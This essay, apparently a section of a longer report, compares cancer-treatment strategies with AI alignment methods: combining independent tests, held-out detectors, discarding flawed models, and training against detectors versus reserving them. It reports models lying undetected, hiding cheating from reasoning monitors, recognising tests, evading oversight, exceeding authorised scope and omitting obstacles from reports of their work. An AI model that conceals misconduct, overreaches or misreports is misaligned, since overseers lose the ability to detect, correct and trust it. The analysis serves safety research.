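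There is less evidence that corrective training creates hidden failures, but it can happen. Cundy and Gleave started with a model that its developers had already trained to be honest, and in some training runs it came to lie in most of its answers. Their reward favoured undetected lies, so a model trained with no detector would probably have lied too, and the detector mainly affected which lies the model told. Inoculation prompting is a clearer example, because the inoculation prompt later produced the Hitler persona far more often than the persona appeared in models trained without inoculation.

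More capable models may be better at recognising tests, as the rise in awareness during capability training suggests. But *Did you lie?* found that lie detectors generally worked better on more capable models. The researchers had not asked those models to evade the detector that reads their reasoning, so that detector might do worse against a capable model that was trying to evade it.

To separate the three explanations, researchers could train some copies of a model against a detector, some for just as long without it, and some only on tasks that improve capability. They would then need to test every copy, and the original, with separately built detectors and on tasks where they already know which answers are misconduct. Wehner and Fritz made part of this comparison for toxicity, in a model with only a billion weights.

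## Which methods of cancer treatment have a counterpart in AI development?

Doctors give drugs in combination, test for cancer that remains after treatment, and cut tumours out. AI developers do something similar when they run several tests on a model, keep some detectors out of training, and discard models that fail. A counterpart to adaptive therapy is harder to find.

### Combination therapy and independent tests

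A misaligned model must evade every test in a set to pass, much as a cancer cell must resist every drug in a combination to survive. In the thought experiment about discarding models, 10 per cent of candidates were aligned, and the test passed 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. The table shows the results of adding more tests of the same quality, again for 1,000 candidates.

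| Tests that a model must pass | Aligned models left | Misaligned models left | Share aligned | Models trained for each one that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 90 | 50% | 6 |
| Two, independent | 81 | 9 | 90% | 11 |
| Three, independent | 73 | 1 | 99% | 14 |
| Two or three that fail on the same models | 90 | 90 | 50% | 6 |

Extra tests have a drawback, as extra drugs do. Each independent test also rejects a tenth of the remaining aligned models, so the developer has to train more candidates.

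Two tests are independent, in the sense used here, if a misaligned model that passes one is no more likely than any other misaligned model to pass the other. Even independent tests will agree about most models if they are good, because both respond to alignment. To measure independence, researchers need models they already know to be misaligned, such as models with planted faults. If each test passes 100 out of 1,000 such models, about 10 should pass both when the tests are independent, and 100 when the tests always miss the same models.

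If two tests had an overlap of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale that Palmer and colleagues used for cross-resistance between lymphoma drugs, 19 of the 1,000 misaligned models would pass both. Aligned models would then make up 83 per cent of the candidates that passed, down from 90 per cent with no overlap. With an overlap of 0.5, they would make up 63 per cent. A trial with 100 planted faults could not detect the smaller overlap, because it would raise the expected number of faulty models passing both tests only from one to about two.

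Overlap between tests raises the combined miss rate by a larger factor when the tests are better. Two independent tests that each miss one misaligned model in 1,000 would together miss one in a million. An overlap of 0.1 would raise that to about one in 10,000, much as a single mutation that causes resistance to both drugs in a combination can make the treatment fail.

Researchers could also copy Palmer and colleagues' method more closely by training each copy of a model against one detector, then measuring how much worse the other detectors became at catching the remaining misconduct. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the results could still make the detectors look more independent than they are.

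The most obvious shared weakness is test awareness. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass any number of them, just as a cell that makes more glutathione can withstand several poisons. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier, according to the OpenAI safety report quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

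OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and "auditor" agents that keep changing a task to provoke misconduct. Fixed tests and replays of real conversations can contain details that look artificial, so a model might recognize both as tests. Observing real work avoids that problem but can miss rare failures.

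However, models that are aware of being tested do not always behave better in tests. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them.

### Residual disease and detectors kept out of training

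A blood test after surgery can detect cancer that the treatment missed. A detector that a developer keeps out of training, often called a held-out detector, can do the same for misbehaviour. In both cases, a negative result does not rule out remaining cells or failures, because they may be below the detection limit or of a kind that the test is not designed to detect.

The comparison fails when a developer uses the test repeatedly. A cancer cell gains nothing by releasing less DNA into the blood, because no treatment kills cells for releasing it. But if a developer keeps changing a model until a held-out detector finds nothing, this process favours models that the detector misses, even if the detector never directly affects the weights. If none of the developer's methods can produce an aligned model, and each misaligned candidate has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least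 one of 20 candidates passes is 88 per cent. If each candidate must pass three independent tests, each with the same 10 per cent pass rate, that chance falls to 2 per cent.

Held-out detectors can also become less useful in other ways. OpenAI turns failures found by its auditor agents into fixed tests, which it uses to compare models and try out remedies. This is sensible, but a test no longer provides an independent check once developers are trying to correct the failure it measures. Newer models may also recognise an old test as artificial when earlier models did not. Developers therefore need a supply of new tests, and auditor agents may help because they change their approach with each model.

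A model's written reasoning is a particularly valuable held-out signal because it can reveal a plan to cheat before the model acts on it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders without that access cannot directly reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.

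OpenAI had a policy against letting graders see a model's reasoning during training, but had not always managed to follow it. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

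Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that misaligned outcomes in one OpenAI test of computer use fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor in OpenAI's tests of how well the model could evade oversight. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests, though monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch certain attempts at sabotage or escape.

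If training hid misbehaviour, one would expect fewer visible failures and a weaker detector. The same results could also appear if Astra became both better behaved and more capable of hiding misconduct, without one causing the other, because the computer-use test measured what Astra did and the monitoring test measured what it could conceal.

Developers could let outsiders control some of the detectors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six in the company for four months. The team will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. An outside detector loses its independence if the developer keeps adjusting models until they pass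 it.

### Eradication and starting again

Deleting a model can remove undetected flaws along with known ones, just as surgery can remove undetected cancer cells along with the known tumor. The developer can then restart from an earlier saved copy of the model, whereas a patient has no earlier copy.

Cancelling a release is a smaller step than deleting the model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September because the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always accurately report what it had done. OpenAI had said that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so the new version had become worse at something the company was trying to improve.

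Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the faults while continuing to refine the underlying model. The company had rejected one version but kept the model it could build others from. Going back to a copy from before the last stage of training would remove the faults if they came from that stage, but if the underlying model already had them, every version built on it would start with them.

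Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most measures, but more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was also one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1's release. GPT-6.2 may have inherited the tendency, or similar training may have produced it again, and the test results don't show which.

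Saved copies can help a developer find when a fault began. Suppose a developer has 64 copies from successive points in training, and the last one fails a test. If the fault never disappears once it has appeared, the developer can find the first copy that fails in six tests, by testing a copy halfway through and then halving the remaining range each time. But an earlier copy may already have the fault and show it too rarely for the test to detect, just as the melanoma patient's first sample may have missed a few resistant cells.

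Discarding a model can also leave its effects in other models, just as removing a tumour leaves behind any cancer that has already spread. Developers use models to write training data and to grade other models' answers, so a fault can spread before anyone finds it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines also call for developers to be able to identify every such use of a misaligned model, so that they can remove its effects if necessary.

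### Could a minor fault hold back a worse one?

Adaptive therapy works only if sensitive cells compete with resistant ones. Faults in a model do not have to compete, because the same weights can make a model flatter users, cheat at programming and leak private data. Correcting the flattery would not normally make the other faults worse.

Two behaviours compete when they are alternative responses to the same situation. In the simplified example of reinforcement learning, open cheating limited the share of hidden cheating until the developer added a detector. A developer could therefore slow the growth of hidden cheating by tolerating the open kind. Rewarding the model for admitting failure would usually be better, because admitting failure competes with both kinds of cheating and does no harm. Cancer treatment has no equivalent, because doctors have no similarly harmless cell that they could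 add to a tumour to compete with the others.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished, but more prone to going beyond its authority. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

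A more persistent model might well be more likely to push past a limit, so tolerating some laziness could reduce overreach. That would be a compromise between two errors, like choosing a lower dose to avoid side effects, rather than competition between them. Results from one model also cannot show that the trade-off is unavoidable. A developer could try to teach a model to persist within its limits and ask before crossing them.

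Inoculation prompting is a closer counterpart because it permits one fault during training to prevent others, but it does not depend on the first fault persisting.

A better reason for developers to leave some unwelcome behaviour alone is that it provides information. If a model writes in its reasoning that it plans to cheat, training it not to write this could remove the warning without stopping the cheating. Tolerating such statements makes the cheating easier to find, though it doesn't suppress it.

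AI developers also use "containment" to mean limiting what a model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. Such limits can prevent harm from a fault that nobody has found, but they do not affect which faults the model has.

### Should developers train on their best detectors or reserve them?

People who favour training on alignment signals point out that developers already do this. Standard methods reward answers that a person or another AI model judges to be good, and that judgement is an imperfect sign of alignment. On this view, developers should choose signals carefully and use several strong ones that fail in different ways. It may then be easier for a model to learn to behave well than to fool all of them.

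Opponents argue that a detector loses much of its value once a model has been trained against it. In one OpenAI experiment, training penalised a model when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its reasoning about programming tasks. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. Opponents conclude that developers should use their best detectors for validation, which means checking a finished model and rejecting it if it fails.

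The better approach depends on how much the training helps. In the table's example, a developer has two independent tests, each as good as assumed earlier, and 10 per cent of models are aligned without training on either. Also in this example, any model trained on a test then passes it, whether or not the model is aligned.

| Use of the two tests | Aligned before the final check | Aligned among models that pass | Models trained for each one that passes |
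|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve both | 10% | 90% | 11 |
| Train on one, which helps a little | 20% | 69% | 4 |
| Train on one, which helps a lot | 50% | 90% | 2 |
| Train on both, which helps a lot | 50% | 50% | 1 |

To match the result of reserving both tests, training on one has to raise the share of aligned models from 10 to 50 per cent. But it needs far fewer training runs, and a company that can afford only two or three runs may never get a model that passes both reserved tests. Supporters of training add that it may work best early on, when a model is too weak to pass the test deceptively and its tendencies are easier to shape.

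Those who would reserve detectors reply that a developer needs a test that played no part in training to tell which row of the table applies. They also think developers who train on a signal should have to show that they have not merely hidden the problem. Supporters of training on detector signals accept that some detectors should stay in reserve, but say that reserving all the good ones would give up a chance to improve the model. They also suggest responses less likely to teach concealment than a simple penalty, such as fixing the task that allowed the cheating or training the model on the general principle it broke.

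The two sides disagree most about whether developers should use a model's reasoning to correct it. One proposal is to train away common faults, such as careless work and reward hacking, and to withhold any model caught scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals. Critics object that if developers use the reasoning to correct common faults, it may no longer reveal scheming.

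The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Cundy and Gleave support training on several accurate signals when developers can measure a failure well. They give much less support for training on the model's reasoning, because developers have few other ways to notice a plan that the model has not yet carried out.
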